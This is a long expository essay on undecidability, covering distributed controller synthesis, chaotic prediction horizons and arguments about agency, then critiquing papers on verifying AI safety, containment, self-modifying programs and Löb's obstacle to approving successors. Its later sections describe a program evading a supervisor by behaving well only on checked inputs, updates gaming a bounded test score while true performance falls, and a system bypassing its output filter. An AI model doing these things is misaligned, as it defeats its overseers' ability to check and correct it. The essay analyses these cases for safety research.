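The upstream copy receives both start signals, so a program written only for that position could cheat as B did. But the shared program can't determine which position it is in. The arbitrary bits on line 3 might happen to match what another copy would print, and a start signal on line 2 might be an arbitrary bit. The specification also fixes everything the upstream copy sends, so the upstream copy can't signal to the downstream copy which position the downstream copy is in. The program must therefore print output that is acceptable in both positions, and Ehlers and Finkbeiner show that this again forces it to print the true run.

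A system that coordinates with a copy of itself can know the other's program exactly. But it can't work out from the program what inputs the copy has received or which of the two copies it is. Because both must run the same program, they also can't use solutions that give them different roles. For example, copies that start in the same state and always receive the same inputs will always act the same way, so they can't choose one of themselves as leader.

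The problem is decidable for identical programs that all see every input. Ehlers and Finkbeiner give an algorithm for this case, in which each copy sees the inputs from its own position, like identical traffic-light controllers around a junction. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of copies. In the undecidable chain, the programs are identical but also have incomplete information.

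### Easy specifications and bounded synthesis

As with halting, particular cases can be easy even though no method works for all of them. Suppose we divide the arbiter's job between A, which sees and grants only client 1's requests, and B, which does the same for client 2. This wiring has a fork, but A can grant access at every odd step and B at every even step, whether or not there are requests. They never grant access at the same time, and no client waits more than one step.

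If A and B had to run the same program from the same starting state, the problem would have no solution. When both clients send requests at every step, both copies receive the same inputs, so at each step either both grant access or neither does.

Restricting the specifications can also make the problem decidable. For example, if each controller's outputs only have to fit its own inputs, the problem splits into two single-controller problems, one for A and one for B. *Distributed Synthesis* (2013) describes a more general class of specifications, which omit the operator "at the next step", for which the problem is decidable in every wiring. The difficulty of a particular design task therefore depends on its specification as well as its wiring.

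The undecidability limits the designer, whereas Fields and colleagues' first corollary concerns what one component can deliberately do to another. Once someone has found the alternating programs for the arbiter, A and B can follow them without knowing anything about each other.

In practice, engineers can use bounded synthesis, which looks for programs with at most a given number of states and raises the limit if there are none. The method translates the wiring and the specification into constraints, which a general-purpose solver tries to satisfy. One constraint is that a controller must respond the same way to situations it can't distinguish. Ehlers and Finkbeiner suggest adding a similar constraint to make all the controllers run the same program.

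For the divided arbiter, a program with one state can only grant access always or never, so no pair of one-state programs is a solution. With two states, each controller has 2⁴ = 16 possible transition tables and four ways to assign outputs to states, which gives 64 programs per controller and 4,096 pairs. These pairs include the alternating programs. Finkbeiner notes that specifications with solutions often have reasonably small ones, even when the theoretical bound on their size is enormous.

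The search can also make use of how the controllers are wired. Once A's program is fixed, only B's is left to find, so the fork is gone. Finkbeiner and Schewe therefore suggest trying different programs for only some of the controllers and using their algorithm to construct the rest.

Jacobs, Tentrup and Zimmermann (2017), in *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics*, explain that bounded synthesis will eventually find a finite-state solution if one exists, but may otherwise run forever. This can happen even when controllers with unlimited memory could satisfy the specification. For example, if M uses more and more tape, the only way to satisfy the first two rules of the halting construction is to print M's endless run, which no finite-state program can do.

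If each controller can have at most 1,000 states, there are finitely many programs to check, so the question is decidable. But a negative answer doesn't rule out a solution with more states.

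## An agent that asks how far ahead it can predict

The controllers in distributed synthesis read their inputs exactly, but physical measurements are usually slightly wrong. In some systems the error grows until a forecast is worthless. Ganguly argues that, because of this, an agent that models itself can't in general compute how far ahead its own predictions are reliable. Poria Azadi, in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, derives unpredictability from autonomy, without any measurement error. To test these arguments, we first have to distinguish chaos from undecidability.

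### An error that doubles

The doubling map moves a point around a circular track of length 1. Each step doubles the point's distance from the starting line and drops any whole laps, so a point at 0.3 moves to 0.6 and then to 0.2.

Any small error in the starting position also doubles with each step. Suppose we measure the position with an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ of a lap, about a trillionth. Suppose also that a prediction is useful until its error reaches 2⁻³, an eighth of a lap. After t steps the error is 2ᵗ⁻⁴⁰, which reaches 2⁻³ when t = 37, so the prediction horizon is 37 steps.

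In binary, doubling a number moves its digits one place to the left. The measurement gives us the first 40 digits, and each step uses one up. After 37 steps we have three left, which is just enough to tell which eighth of the track the point is on. Measuring 80 digits would locate the starting position a trillion times more precisely but extend the horizon only to 77 steps.

Roughly, a system is chaotic if small errors grow exponentially like this. Its long-run behaviour can still be easy to work out if the starting position is known exactly. A point that starts at 1/7 moves to 2/7, then to 4/7, then back to 1/7, so it never enters the first eighth of the track. Any other fraction also leads to a cycle, because repeatedly doubling a fraction with denominator q can produce at most q different positions.

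### Undecidable motion from an exact start

The physicist Cristopher Moore (not the Edward Moore who studied black boxes) described systems with the opposite combination in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (1990). He started from a chaotic map that, like doubling, only shifts a sequence of digits. Predicting this map takes a lot of data but very little computation, because we can find a digit t steps from now by looking t places further along the sequence.

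Moore then let the rule change a few digits near the point before each shift, and made the direction of the shift depend on those digits. In one example, the rule replaces 1.10 with 0.11 and then shifts everything one place to the left. Rules like this can imitate any Turing machine. The digits hold the machine's tape, a few of them near the point record its internal state, and the shift moves the tape past the head. The digits also give the coordinates of a position in a square, and the machine halts exactly if that position ever enters a certain region. No program can decide whether this will happen for every starting position, even if the coordinates are exact fractions.

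Errors in these systems typically grow more slowly than exponentially, because shifts in one direction partly undo shifts in the other. In an example that Moore simulated, the number of times the error had doubled after t steps grew roughly like √t. If it were exactly √t, our measurement would stay useful for 37² = 1,369 steps. Undecidability therefore doesn't require chaos, though the two can occur together. In *Decidability and Universality in Symbolic Dynamical Systems*, Delvenne, Kürka and Blondel constructed a chaotic system that can carry out any computation.

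Moore also showed how to build such a system from a single particle bouncing between curved mirrors in three dimensions. Miranda and Ramos (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, proved that a flat table with fixed walls is enough, although parts of the walls have to curve back and forth infinitely many times. Moore thought it plausible that three bodies moving under gravity are equally complex. *Biological arrow of time* presents this as established, but Miranda and Ramos discuss it only as a possibility.

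### Noise can make the long run easier

The particle can store an unlimited tape only because its position has infinitely many digits. In Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025), Wolpert calls the undecidability results profound but says they have "no implications for humans", who never deal with infinite precision. Moore disagrees, and the article points out that scientists need infinite theories to approximate the real world, for example when they treat the ocean as a continuous fluid. Both have a point, because the theorems rule out a general method for solving the equations we use to describe a ball in a box, but they don't limit what we can find out about a real ball in a real box.

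Limited precision can make possible some predictions that undecidability would otherwise rule out. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012) proved this in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* for systems whose state stays within a bounded region and receives a small random push at every step. For almost every size of push, a program can compute the system's possible long-run statistics, such as how often it visits a given area, even if no program could do so without the noise. The noise keeps overwriting the distant digits that would hold a Turing machine's tape, so the system resembles a computer with limited memory. Similarly, a weather forecaster may be unable to say whether it will rain on Wednesday but still be able to give a good distribution of temperatures for a date next year.

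This result requires noise in the system itself. If the system has no noise and only our measurements are imprecise, undecidability can remain. Delvenne and colleagues ask whether at least one starting point in one region ever reaches another region. For some systems, no program can answer this for every pair of regions.

### Ganguly's argument

Ganguly models an agent as a reasoner R, a predictor P and an internal model M, which includes a partial description of R and P. The agent's horizon is the longest time for which P's predictions stay within a tolerance δ of the truth from every starting state. Ganguly claims that if R is consistent, it can't compute this horizon for arbitrary deterministic environments in which errors grow exponentially.

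The argument begins with a standard formula. If the starting error is ε, the error after t steps is at least Cεe^(λt), where C is a constant and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate at which small errors grow. The horizon is then

T = (1/λ) ln(δ/(Cε)).

For the doubling map, λ = ln 2 and C = 1, so T = ln(2³⁷)/ln 2 = 37. An agent can do this calculation as easily as anyone else, whether or not its model includes a description of itself.

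The formula for the lower bound on the error describes how small errors typically grow while they are still small, which is enough to estimate a horizon. It doesn't hold for every starting point or for all time. A point at 0 stays at 0, so a predictor that stores 0 exactly is right about it forever. For other points, the formula gives an error of a whole lap after 40 steps, but two points on the track are never more than half a lap apart.

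#### Where the halting problem enters

Ganguly next argues that R would have to check the predictor's accuracy for every t, which leads to the halting problem. But if errors are certain to exceed the tolerance eventually, R can stop at the first t for which they do. If the agent knows the environment's rule, the rule is computable, and the possible states fill a bounded region, the agent can estimate the worst error after one step, two steps and so on, as precisely as it likes. For the doubling map, this search ends around step 37. (If the worst error at some step exactly equals the tolerance, the estimates might never show whether it exceeds the tolerance, but allowing a 1% margin in the tolerance avoids this.) The assumption that errors always grow therefore makes the horizon computable, which is the opposite of what Ganguly wants to prove.

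The halting problem does apply if "arbitrary environments" can include some that stay predictable forever. For any program p, we can build an environment that displays 0 while p is running. If p halts, the environment starts displaying the position of a point that follows the doubling map, and the agent has measured the point's starting position to 40 binary digits. The agent's horizon is about 1,037 steps if p halts after 1,000 steps, and unlimited if p never halts. A program that could compute the horizon for all such environments would therefore solve the halting problem.

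This proves a version of Ganguly's claim. The difficulty comes from requiring one method to work for every environment, including those that can run any program. It doesn't depend on self-modelling, because an outside observer trying to compute the agent's horizon would face the same problem. It doesn't depend on finite precision either, which only determines how long the predictions last after p halts.

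An agent that doesn't know the rule that governs its environment has a different problem. Like Edward Moore's experimenter, it can't be sure from observation alone that it won't be surprised later.

#### The shadowing lemma

The shadowing lemma guarantees that, in certain chaotic systems, a trajectory computed with only a small rounding error at each step stays close to some real trajectory that starts from a slightly different state. Where the lemma applies, it guarantees that the two stay close even after the computed horizon, which counters Ganguly's argument that the agent can't prove this.

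It can even make long-run questions decidable. Delvenne and colleagues proved this for symbolic systems, whose states are sequences of digits, if a program can work out how small the rounding errors have to be. The program can then replace the system with a finite diagram of which regions can follow which. For the doubling map, we can divide the track into eight arcs, labelled by the first three binary digits of the position. From arc 001 a point can move only to 010 or 011, and from 011 only to 110 or 111, so some points in arc 001 reach arc 111 in two steps. We can use the diagram to work out what can ever happen, but not to predict a particular measured point any further ahead.

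#### Gödel's second theorem

Ganguly's last step uses Gödel's theorem that a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The claim that P is accurate forever has the same logical form as a claim of consistency, since both are claims that something never happens. Ganguly infers that because R can't prove its own consistency, it can't be relied on to verify that P is accurate forever.

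To use Gödel's theorem, one has to show that proving the predictor's accuracy would also prove R's consistency. It isn't enough that both are claims that something never happens, because R can easily prove some claims of that kind, such as that the program "print 0 forever" never prints 1. Ganguly doesn't show that the accuracy proof would give a consistency proof, and says only that some combination of R, P and M is bound to produce a true statement that R can't prove.

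To construct such a case, let the environment display 0 while it searches through all of R's possible proofs for a contradiction, and let it become unpredictable if it finds one. If R is consistent, an agent that always predicts 0 will always be right. But R can't prove this, because the proof would establish R's own consistency. Self-reference does matter here, since the environment is built from R's own rules, but it limits only what the agent can prove about its predictions, not their accuracy. Another reasoner that takes R's consistency as an axiom can immediately prove that the agent is always right.

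### What self-reference adds to finite precision

For the doubling map, self-reference does not change how far ahead an agent can predict. An agent on the track and an observer beside it have the same prediction horizon if they know the same 40 digits.

Self-reference can add a limit if the environment reacts to what the agent says about its horizon. Suppose the agent has to announce an exact number n, and the environment then displays 0 for n + 1 steps before becoming unpredictable. Any number the agent announces is wrong, for the same reason as any announcement to the lamp box. But the agent can truthfully say "at least n steps", which is usually all that people who rely on its forecasts need.

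*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* draws a practical rule from cases like this. A system that guarantees its predictions about an experiment must not let the description it analyses reach any component that can still change the result during the same run. The paper calls designs that follow this rule "Gödel-safe". These designs remove the contradiction, but an agent that knows only 40 digits of a point's position still can't predict the point's position more than 37 steps ahead.

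A short horizon needn't prevent control. If the agent can measure the point again every 30 steps with the same precision, its predictions stay within the tolerance. Ganguly suggests that finite horizons might explain why language models drift in long chains of reasoning, but stresses that this is an illustration, not an empirical finding. Even if errors do grow this way, a model that can check intermediate results can correct some of them early.

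### Does autonomy imply undecidability?

Azadi defines an agent as autonomous if it meets three conditions:

- Its internal state doesn't depend only on its current input.
- Its own internal logic helps determine its actions.
- It can read from its environment and write to it.

A robot vacuum cleaner can meet all three. It keeps track of how long it has been running, turns left every tenth step whatever its bumper registers, and senses the room and changes it by removing dirt. If we describe the room as a grid of squares that are either clean or dirty, the robot and the room together have finitely many states. A simulation can therefore settle whether the robot will ever reach a given square, so meeting the definition isn't enough to make such questions undecidable.

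Azadi's first theorem gets universal computation from two further assumptions. The first is that an autonomous agent can achieve arbitrary goals. One of the goals in the proof is to carry out the steps of a universal Turing machine, so the agent must be capable of universal computation. The second is that the environment can serve as the machine's unlimited tape. This lets an agent with a small memory do any computation, just as a clerk with a few simple rules could with an endless supply of paper. So the undecidability is a property of the agent and its environment together.

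The proof builds an autonomous agent that imitates a universal machine. This shows that some autonomous agents can imitate one, but Azadi concludes that all of them can. The statement of the next theorem, that autonomy implies undecidability, omits arbitrary goals, but its proof still depends on the earlier construction. Azadi also argues that systems weaker than a universal machine have only decidable properties, but Rice had already shown that this is false for programs that always halt.

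Undecidability therefore doesn't separate autonomous systems from others, though Azadi intends it to. The vacuum cleaner is autonomous by the definition, but its future is decidable. Moore's particle has an undecidable future, though it has no goals and makes no decisions. Azadi acknowledges that real systems have finite resources and leaves the effect of this to future work. He also says that AI systems can't have genuine agency, though the three conditions don't exclude computer programs.

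### Self-reference in cellular automata and living things

*Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics* (Prokopenko, Harré and colleagues, 2017) identifies three properties that allow a system's behaviour to be undecidable: the system must be able to treat programs as data, access unlimited space, and implement negation. The paper shows how these work together in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive.

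In the Game of Life, a suitably arranged block of 2,048 by 2,048 cells behaves like a single giant cell that updates once every 35,328 steps. A grid of these blocks can run the Game of Life inside the Game of Life. Prokopenko and colleagues use this kind of grid to repeat the halting proof with automata in place of programs. Their contrary automaton runs the same simulation as the supposed decider but swaps the meanings of the two final patterns, "accepts" and "rejects or runs forever".

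The negation lies only in how someone interprets the patterns. The cells follow the same rules as before and nothing on the grid is contradictory, so the proof shows only that no automaton can always produce a correct final pattern. An undecidable system also doesn't have to model itself. For example, Moore's particle carries no description of itself or of the mirrors around it.

*Biological arrow of time*, which Prokopenko wrote with different colleagues, discusses systems that do contain descriptions of themselves. An organism's genome is a compressed description of the organism, so a cell can pass on the design by copying its DNA. Ants that follow and reinforce a scent trail can find a short path to food, but no ant carries a map of the path, so copying it would require copying the whole pattern of scent. Army ants that lose the trail sometimes follow each other in a circle until they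 die, which the paper attributes to the lack of any stored record of where they were going.

The paper conjectures that such self-descriptions create a tension that drives evolution. There are always more possible organisms than a given code can describe, and the paper interprets this gap as a form of undecidability. Living systems go on by extending the code or inventing a new one, as when single cells began to form multicellular organisms. This opens up new possibilities, some of which the new code can't describe, so the process never ends. The paper compares each extension to giving a Turing machine an oracle for its halting problem, which produces a more powerful machine with its own halting problem. This is an interpretation, and the paper doesn't claim that organisms contain oracles.

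The comparison with undecidability seems loose. A stretch of DNA with ten letters has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, too few to give each of two million designs its own. A similar shortage prevents a memory from holding a full record of itself. One more letter would fix the shortage in the DNA, but no program can solve the halting problem, however long it is. The biological account is more convincing without undecidability. A self-description that leaves things out can still be good enough to copy, and later generations can extend it.

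## Checking whether an AI program, or its rewritten successor, is safe

People who build an AI program would like to check that it is safe before they run it, and again whenever it rewrites itself. Several papers use Turing's and Rice's theorems to argue that no one can do this reliably. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known version of the argument.

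### The harming problem

Alfonseca and colleagues define the harming problem as writing a program Harm(R, D) that takes any program R and input D, always halts, and outputs "true" exactly when running R on D would harm humans. A control program could then call Harm first and run R on D only if Harm outputs "false".

Harm, a procedure that decides whether any given program would harm people, can't exist. The proof assumes that some instruction HarmHumans() harms people and finishes in a finite time. For any Turing machine T and input I, we can write a program that runs T on I in isolation and then executes HarmHumans(). This program harms people if and only if T halts on I, so Harm could be used to solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

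The argument is the same reduction that proves Rice's theorem, and it doesn't depend on the program being intelligent. If we replace HarmHumans() with an instruction that deletes every file on a computer, the same proof shows that no program can decide which programs will do that. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people use smartphones every day without a proof that the next app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

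The theorem rules out only deciding in advance whether a program will do harm. In the proof, the program does harm through a single explicit instruction, so a monitor could let it run and stop it when it reaches that instruction, without predicting whether T halts. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, describes the result as showing that one can't decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm. That is true only if the action can start something the monitor can't follow, such as a program on someone else's computer.

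### From arbitrary programs to one system

A limit on checking arbitrary programs doesn't by itself apply to one particular superintelligent system. To extend the limit to such a system, Alfonseca and colleagues further assume that its program R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that its input D can be anything such a machine could receive, and that R's language contains HarmHumans(). They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

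With R fixed and D unrestricted, this resembles Davis's version of the halting problem for a single machine. But the reduction works only if R runs T on I and then executes HarmHumans() when its input describes that task. The assumption is only that R could do so. For example, a program that simulates any Turing machine on request and prints the result meets the assumption. Its language contains HarmHumans(), but its code never uses the instruction, so it never harms anyone, and "false" is the correct answer for this R on every input.

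Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. But whether he will attack his neighbour doesn't depend on which machines he can simulate. Their proof requires a system that carries out any instructions it receives, including harmful ones. It is undecidable which inputs would lead such a system to cause harm, but we already know that the system is dangerous.

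They also compare containment with the busy beaver problem, the problem of deciding whether a given Turing machine with n states writes the most symbols of all n-state machines that halt. No program can decide this for every n. They acknowledge that some program can decide it for each particular n, although these programs must become more complex without limit as n grows. The five-state case was open in 2021. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled it in 2024, partly by writing special proofs for individual machines.

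Alfonseca and colleagues say that in practice we have to accept a small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. But a controller can make all its errors on the safe side by blocking some harmless programs, as a strict type checker does. Such a controller doesn't meet their definition of containment, which requires it to allow every harmless run.

### Designs that someone can prove safe

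Developers don't have to check arbitrary programs, because they choose which program to build. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) base their argument on this in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI always behaves acceptably, but propose building systems from a finite set of verified components, using a finite set of ways to combine them that preserve the verified property. Developers can build infinitely many systems this way, all of which have the property.

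They most want to preserve halting. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, so it always halts, and so does any finite stack of such networks. Since the input has a fixed length, one could in principle test every input. But there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white pictures of even 10 by 10 pixels.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. Let J(i, o) be a program that checks whether output o is acceptable for input i. The system runs the network, applies J to the result, and replaces any output that J rejects with a default that J accepts. Every output of the combined system then satisfies J, however complicated the network is. The filter runs after the network finishes, so nobody has to predict the network's output.

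Loops can break the guarantee. A language model writes text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which might never come, so developers cap the length. An agent adds another loop by calling the model repeatedly. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), proposes a counter that forces the whole system into a final state. It aims for a number of cases closer to 2⁸⁰ than to 2¹˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰, with only about 32 final states, so that human experts can examine each final state.

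Melo and colleagues stress that a decidable system isn't necessarily aligned, and that the same method can produce a provably misaligned one. They assume that someone has already written J, though they regard writing it as the main practical difficulty. They also assume that J accepts at least one output for every input, but an aircraft in flight may have no safe default. If J checks only one output at a time, it might approve a thousand small payments that together empty a bank account.

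Combining verified parts is also harder for J than for halting. Suppose J accepts an output if it differs from the input by at most 1. A component that adds 1 passes, but two in a row add 2 and fail. Each property needs its own proof that the permitted combinations preserve it.

Alfonseca and colleagues rejected restricted designs because, they argued, a superintelligence would need a Turing-complete language, one in which people can write any computable function, and would take the state of the world as its input. But a language can be Turing-complete without every program in it being hard to verify.

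Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, adds that Rice's theorem doesn't cover every safety question, because it applies only to semantic properties, which depend on the function a program computes. For example, a program that sends a car's brake command after a millisecond and one that sends it after a minute may compute the same function, but only the first is safe. This weakens Alfonseca and colleagues' claim that Rice's theorem makes it undecidable whether a machine is intelligent. It doesn't affect their proof about harm, which uses a direct reduction from the halting problem.

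### All finite machines, and one finite machine

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that restricting AI to finite, halting machines changes the difficulty of verifying alignment but doesn't remove it. He uses Rice's theorem for unbounded inputs and, for finite machines, a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

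Trakhtenbrot's theorem states that no program can list exactly the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. First-order logic can express "and", "or", "not", "for every object" and "there is an object". A finite structure consists of finitely many objects and the relations between them.

The proof again starts from the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, we can write a sentence that describes a finite table of M's run. The first row is M's starting configuration, each later row follows from the one before, and some row contains the halting state. Such a table exists if and only if M halts, so if M never halts, the negation of the sentence is true in every finite structure. If a program could list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure, we could run it alongside M until either M halted or the negated sentence appeared. One of these would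 always happen, so we could decide the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita interprets the finite structures as hardware configurations. One can check a safety property on any particular configuration, but no general method can check it on all of them. He argues that an AI needs a guarantee covering every configuration because it might modify itself into any of them.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every specification, but a short proof can still cover machines of every size that share a particular design. For example, Melo and colleagues' filter works for halting models of any size. Its guarantee survives self-modification unless the system can remove or bypass the filter.

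Checking one finite machine is possible in principle but can be extremely slow. Suppose a controller has n bits of memory and receives outside signals, and we want to know whether any series of signals can lead it from its starting state to a forbidden one. The controller has 2ⁿ possible states, so if it can reach the forbidden state, it can do so in fewer than 2ⁿ steps.

A checker can save memory by repeatedly halving the problem. To find out whether the controller can get from state a to state b within 2ᵏ steps, the checker tries every midpoint m. It checks whether the controller can get from a to m in half the steps, then reuses the same memory to check m to b. There are n levels of halving, and each stores only a few n-bit states. For n = 300 this takes a few hundred thousand bits, which any phone has. But the checker may have to try 2³⁰⁰ midpoints at every level, so it would never finish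 in practice.

No one knows a fast method that works for all such controllers. A controller with n bits of memory can carry out any computation that fits in them, so a polynomial-time checker would also solve every problem that needs only polynomial memory. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, though nobody has proved it. Their assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods, although Gumbau Mezquita says it rules out every method faster than exponential in some cases.

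These are worst cases. If a controller's valve depends on only three of its 300 bits, and those three depend only on one another, the checker can ignore the other 297 and examine eight states.

### What "not solvable" means

Großmann's November 2026 paper argues that alignment is "not solvable" even when someone has specified exactly what the system should do. In support, it cites results on how hard various systems are to verify.

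| What one wants to check | Difficulty in the worst case |
| --- | --- |
| Simple properties of networks built from ReLU units | NP-complete |
| A strict safety requirement on an expressive policy, in some settings | coNP-complete |
| A finite-state system against a temporal-logic specification | PSPACE-complete |
| Simple properties of a simplified kind of transformer, the design behind language models | EXPSPACE-complete |
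| Non-trivial properties of general programs | Undecidable |

The coNP-complete problems are among the hardest for which a counterexample is quick to check. The EXPSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a program can solve with exponential memory.

The first row shows where the difficulty comes from. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that input is positive, and 0 otherwise. Once we fix which units output 0, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly check whether it violates a simple limit. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of zero and nonzero units to check.

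Großmann claims that no general method can guarantee alignment under open-ended conditions, but acknowledges that these results don't make every restricted system hard to verify and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable. Melo and colleagues could accept the claim, since they advise developers to choose systems that are easy to verify.

A more serious objection to safety proofs is that any guarantee depends on the specification and the model of the world behind it. Suppose someone proves that a robot arm always slows down when its sensors detect a person. The proof doesn't protect a person whom the sensors miss. Großmann also points out that rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion. Neither problem comes from undecidability, and a faster or more powerful checker wouldn't remove them.

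### When the program rewrites itself

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification by a computable rule Φ, which turns the text of any program x into the text of its successor Φ(x). He assumes that programs that compute the same function have successors that compute the same function, that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe and has an unsafe successor. He proves that no program can decide, for every x, whether x and its successor have the same status, safe or unsafe. Under his assumptions, having the same status as its successor is a non-trivial semantic property of x, so Rice's theorem applies.

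His theorem doesn't imply his conclusion that, even if we know the present program is safe, no algorithm can determine whether its successor will be. In his own example, "safe" means halting on every input, and each successor runs forever on every input except 0. No successor is safe, so the correct answer is always "no". The theorem holds in this example only because we can't always tell whether the present program, x, is safe.

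The conclusion is true for some other rules. Suppose "safe" means that the output for input 0 is an even number, and each successor treats input n as its predecessor treated n + 1. Consider a program that outputs 0 on input 0 and, on input 1, runs some program p and then outputs 0 if p halts. This program is safe, but its successor is safe if and only if p halts.

Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety, but the same rule provides a counterexample. If the first program doubles its input n, its successor outputs 2n + 2, the next outputs 2n + 4, and so on. The behaviour changes at every step, yet the output for input 0 is always even, and one line of algebra proves this for every successor.

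Gumbau Mezquita also doesn't think that a second AI could supervise the first. He argues that if the supervisor is weaker, the first AI can evade it, and if it is equally capable, it is just as hard to verify. He proves that a program can evade a supervisor that sees only finitely many of its outputs, because it can behave well on the inputs that produce them and badly on others. But a supervisor can also read the program's text, and a proof about the text can cover infinitely many inputs, as it does for the doubling program. A proof checker can be a short program that always halts, even if finding the proof took a far more capable system. Gumbau Mezquita himself lists this method, known as proof-carrying code, and notes that it prevents the system from taking safe actions for which it has no short enough proof.

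#### Updates that respond to the check

A rewritten program might also react to the check itself. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a gate V that must accept or reject each proposed replacement q for a program p. In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. By the recursion theorem, there is a program q that runs V on the pair (p, q), outputs 0 if V accepts, and outputs 1 if V rejects. If p scores 0, then q is an improvement exactly when V rejects it.

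No gate can meet even the weaker requirement of finding one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. The list can consist of a similar q followed by copies of p. If the gate chooses q, then q is not an improvement, and if it doesn't, then q is the only improvement and the gate has missed it. A gate that tosses coins and errs at most a third of the time fails too, because a program could work through all the possible tosses and turn it into a gate that never errs.

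The theorem still allows a gate that never accepts a bad update but rejects some good ones. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can find every improvement in a finite list if it scores programs only on what they do within T steps. If the gate tests the contrary program q by running it for T steps, q can't finish running the gate within that time, much as Lloyd's contrary decider has not finished by its deadline.

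The bounded score can then rise while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this happens at every step. As a simple illustration, suppose a program has to answer 10,000 questions and the gate tests 100 of them. If each update corrects one tested answer and makes ten untested ones wrong, 50 updates raise the bounded score by 50 and lower the true score by 450.

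### Löb's theorem

An agent could try to prove for itself that its successor is better, without relying on an outside check. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is designed to do this. As Bill Hibbard explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), one part of the program acts while another searches for a replacement program and a proof that it will achieve higher utility. When the search succeeds, the replacement takes over. This is harder if the successor will also act on proofs, because the agent then has to trust those proofs before seeing them.

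Let T be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □X for the statement that T proves X. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves "□X implies X", then T proves X (Löb's theorem). *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) interprets the premise as trust, so that a system that trusts its own proofs of X can already prove X.

The proof uses three facts about T. If T proves X, it also proves □X. T can prove that □(X implies Y) and □X together imply □Y. And T can prove that □X implies □□X. Now suppose T proves "□X implies X".

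1. T can express a sentence L that is equivalent to "□L implies X". This is self-reference of the kind that lets a program obtain its own text.
2. T reasons that if it proves L, it also proves "□L implies X". It would then prove □L as well, and therefore X. So T proves "□L implies □X".
3. Combining this with the assumption, T proves "□L implies X".
4. But this is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore also □L.
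5. From □L and step 3, T proves X.

If X is the statement 0 = 1, then "□X implies X" is equivalent to the claim that T is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's second theorem.

### Why an agent can't approve its equal

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to agents that build their own successors. Suppose an agent acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. Before building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T, it needs a proof that everything the successor does will be safe.

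The agent can read its successor's program, so for any action b, it can prove that if the successor does b, then T proves that b is safe. To conclude that b is safe, the agent must also prove that if T proves b is safe, then b is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this implication only if it already proves that b is safe. The agent would therefore need its own proof for every action its successor might take, which would defeat the purpose of building a successor.

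For example, suppose the agent has proved that pressing a button is unsafe. To approve the successor, it must prove that the successor will never find a proof that pressing the button is safe. Such a proof could exist only if T were inconsistent. The agent therefore has to prove, in effect, that T is consistent, which it can't do if T is consistent.

If everything T proves is true, the successor is still as safe as the agent that built it, and an outsider who assumes that T is sound can prove this. The agent can't prove it using only T, even with more time or more information about the successor.

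### Proposed ways round the obstacle

One way for an agent to approve a successor is to give it a weaker proof system. An agent that reasons with a system T, plus the assumption that T's proofs about safety are correct, can approve a successor that uses T alone. But that successor can approve only agents with still weaker systems, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

Another way is to restrict what the successor may do. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver explains that an agent has to vouch in advance for every judgement its successor might make, which is harder than accepting one particular judgement. He suggests letting the successor think but not act. For a program that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

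*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if the agent can form self-referential sentences. It proposes two logics in which Löb's argument no longer works.

Limiting the length of proofs doesn't avoid Löb's theorem, because the theorem also has a bounded version. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies it to programs that play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One such program cooperates if it finds a proof, up to length k, that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. When it plays against a copy of itself, a short enough proof that the copies cooperate would be found by both and make both cooperate, so the statement is true if it is provable. By the bounded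 theorem, such a proof exists once k is large enough, and both copies cooperate. Löb's theorem helps two equal agents rely on each other here because finding the proof causes the behaviour it predicts, whereas proving that an action is safe doesn't cause it to be safe.

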